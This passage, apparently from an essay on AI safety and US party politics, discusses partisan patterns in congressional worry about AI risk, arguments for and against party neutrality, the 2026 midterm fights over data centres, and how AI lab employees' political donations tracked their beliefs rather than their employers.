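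Most of the members with the highest existential-risk scores were Democrats, but the author admits that the plot as a whole looks mostly like noise. Some of the gap between the parties may come from the scoring instructions, which counted fear for humanity rather than for the United States alone, so a conservative who described the same catastrophe as a threat to America would have scored lower.

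One commenter, who had recently started working in politics, warned that members can say they are worried about an issue and then vote against every bill that addresses it. Language models also give inconsistent scores, though the author spot-checked some and found them reasonable. Newsweek's scorecard, which included votes, found the parties close on safety. Both findings can be true, because a dozen very worried Democrats would hardly move the average of a party with more than 200 members.

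### Should AI safety stay out of party politics?

The usual argument for staying neutral is that power changes hands. If opposing AI safety became part of Republican identity, any rules Democrats passed would last only until Republicans could repeal them, much as Trump revoked Biden's executive order. Legislators would also stop judging proposals on their merits, which is Yudkowsky's old worry about politics. *What Washington Says About AGI* finds that Democrats outnumber Republicans among the most worried members of Congress, and calls this troubling for that reason.

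Neutrality also has disadvantages. A proposal that offends nobody is easy to ignore, and a cause that neither party adopts misses out on the donors, staff and sometimes the majority that a party would bring.

In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (2026), Garrison Lovely, a journalist who posts on LessWrong as garrison, argues that partisan support does little harm to an issue that is already popular. Trump retreated on tariffs and on his immigration crackdown in Minneapolis because both policies were unpopular and intense criticism from Democrats hurt him. When Sanders came out against Flock's surveillance cameras, many right-wingers agreed with him while insulting him. On this view, politicians can improve their own image by adopting a popular cause without damaging the cause.

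Lovely also wants more outreach to the right. He thinks Trump may be the only person who could halt frontier AI development, and that Trump would do so only under heavy political pressure because he expects a halt to hurt the stock market. Lovely adds that most organisations will take money from a donor who also funds the other side, unless the donor is as notorious a partisan as George Soros or Charles Koch.

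That exception could matter a lot, because the White House's attacks on EA are an attempt to give the movement's donors just that kind of reputation. Lovely's examples also all suit his argument. Gun control fits it less well. Large majorities of Americans have long supported background checks for all gun sales, but the issue divides the parties and Congress has never required them. A policy can be popular with voters in both parties and still fail because one party's legislators fear the party's activists and donors.

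The midterms support Lovely's view of voters. Democrats campaigned against data centres in many races, and measures opposing data centres still passed almost everywhere they were on the ballot. If Democratic support could easily turn conservatives against a popular cause, some of those measures should have failed in conservative areas. Voters had only a few months to react, though, and partisan loyalties can take years to change opinion.

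The evidence on legislators is less comforting. Candidates fought over data centres more than any other AI issue, and data centres were the only one of Newsweek's five issues on which the parties were far apart. The campaign may not have caused this split, since Republicans had other reasons to support data centres, including Trump's enthusiasm for them. But it does show that Congress can be deeply divided on an issue even when voters agree.

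The results also expose a weakness in Public First's approach. It spent money to gain Republican allies, but most of those it backed in close races lost in the wave. Democrats cannot replace those allies on their own, because Trump can veto whatever they pass and overriding him takes two thirds of both chambers, which requires many Republican votes. Lovely's plan to put public pressure on Trump and Public First's plan to court Republican legislators are two ways to deal with that veto, and the field could pursue both. The populists' hope of making AI a Democratic issue is hard to reconcile with either plan.

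### Party, employer or beliefs about AI

Molly White told NPR that the fight between the networks mirrored the commercial rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. That fairly describes the companies' leaders, since Brockman and Amodei funded opposite sides, but not their employees. Mission Local found that 16 OpenAI employees gave $86,000 to Bores, whom their own president's super PAC was attacking, and 17 gave $93,000 to Wiener, whose SB 1047 OpenAI had opposed. Two more gave $205,000 to Guardrails Alliance. The OpenAI donors supported the same candidates as Anthropic's, although many would profit if OpenAI won the AI race.

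The donors' beliefs about AI explain their giving better than their employment does. The donors were not typical employees, and according to Transformer, many of the largest donors at OpenAI seemed to work on safety. But if company loyalty or stock had determined their giving, they would have given as Brockman did or not at all.

Their left-leaning politics helps to explain why nearly all the gifts to individual candidates went to Democrats, but not why Public First has a Republican arm. If the movement had simply followed its sympathies, it would have spent only against Republicans, as Tomorrow Together did. Public First formed when Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress, and any group that wanted a federal law needed Republican votes. Its choice of candidates reflects that situation more than its donors' politics, so its spending in 2028 could look quite different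 if Democrats win the presidency.
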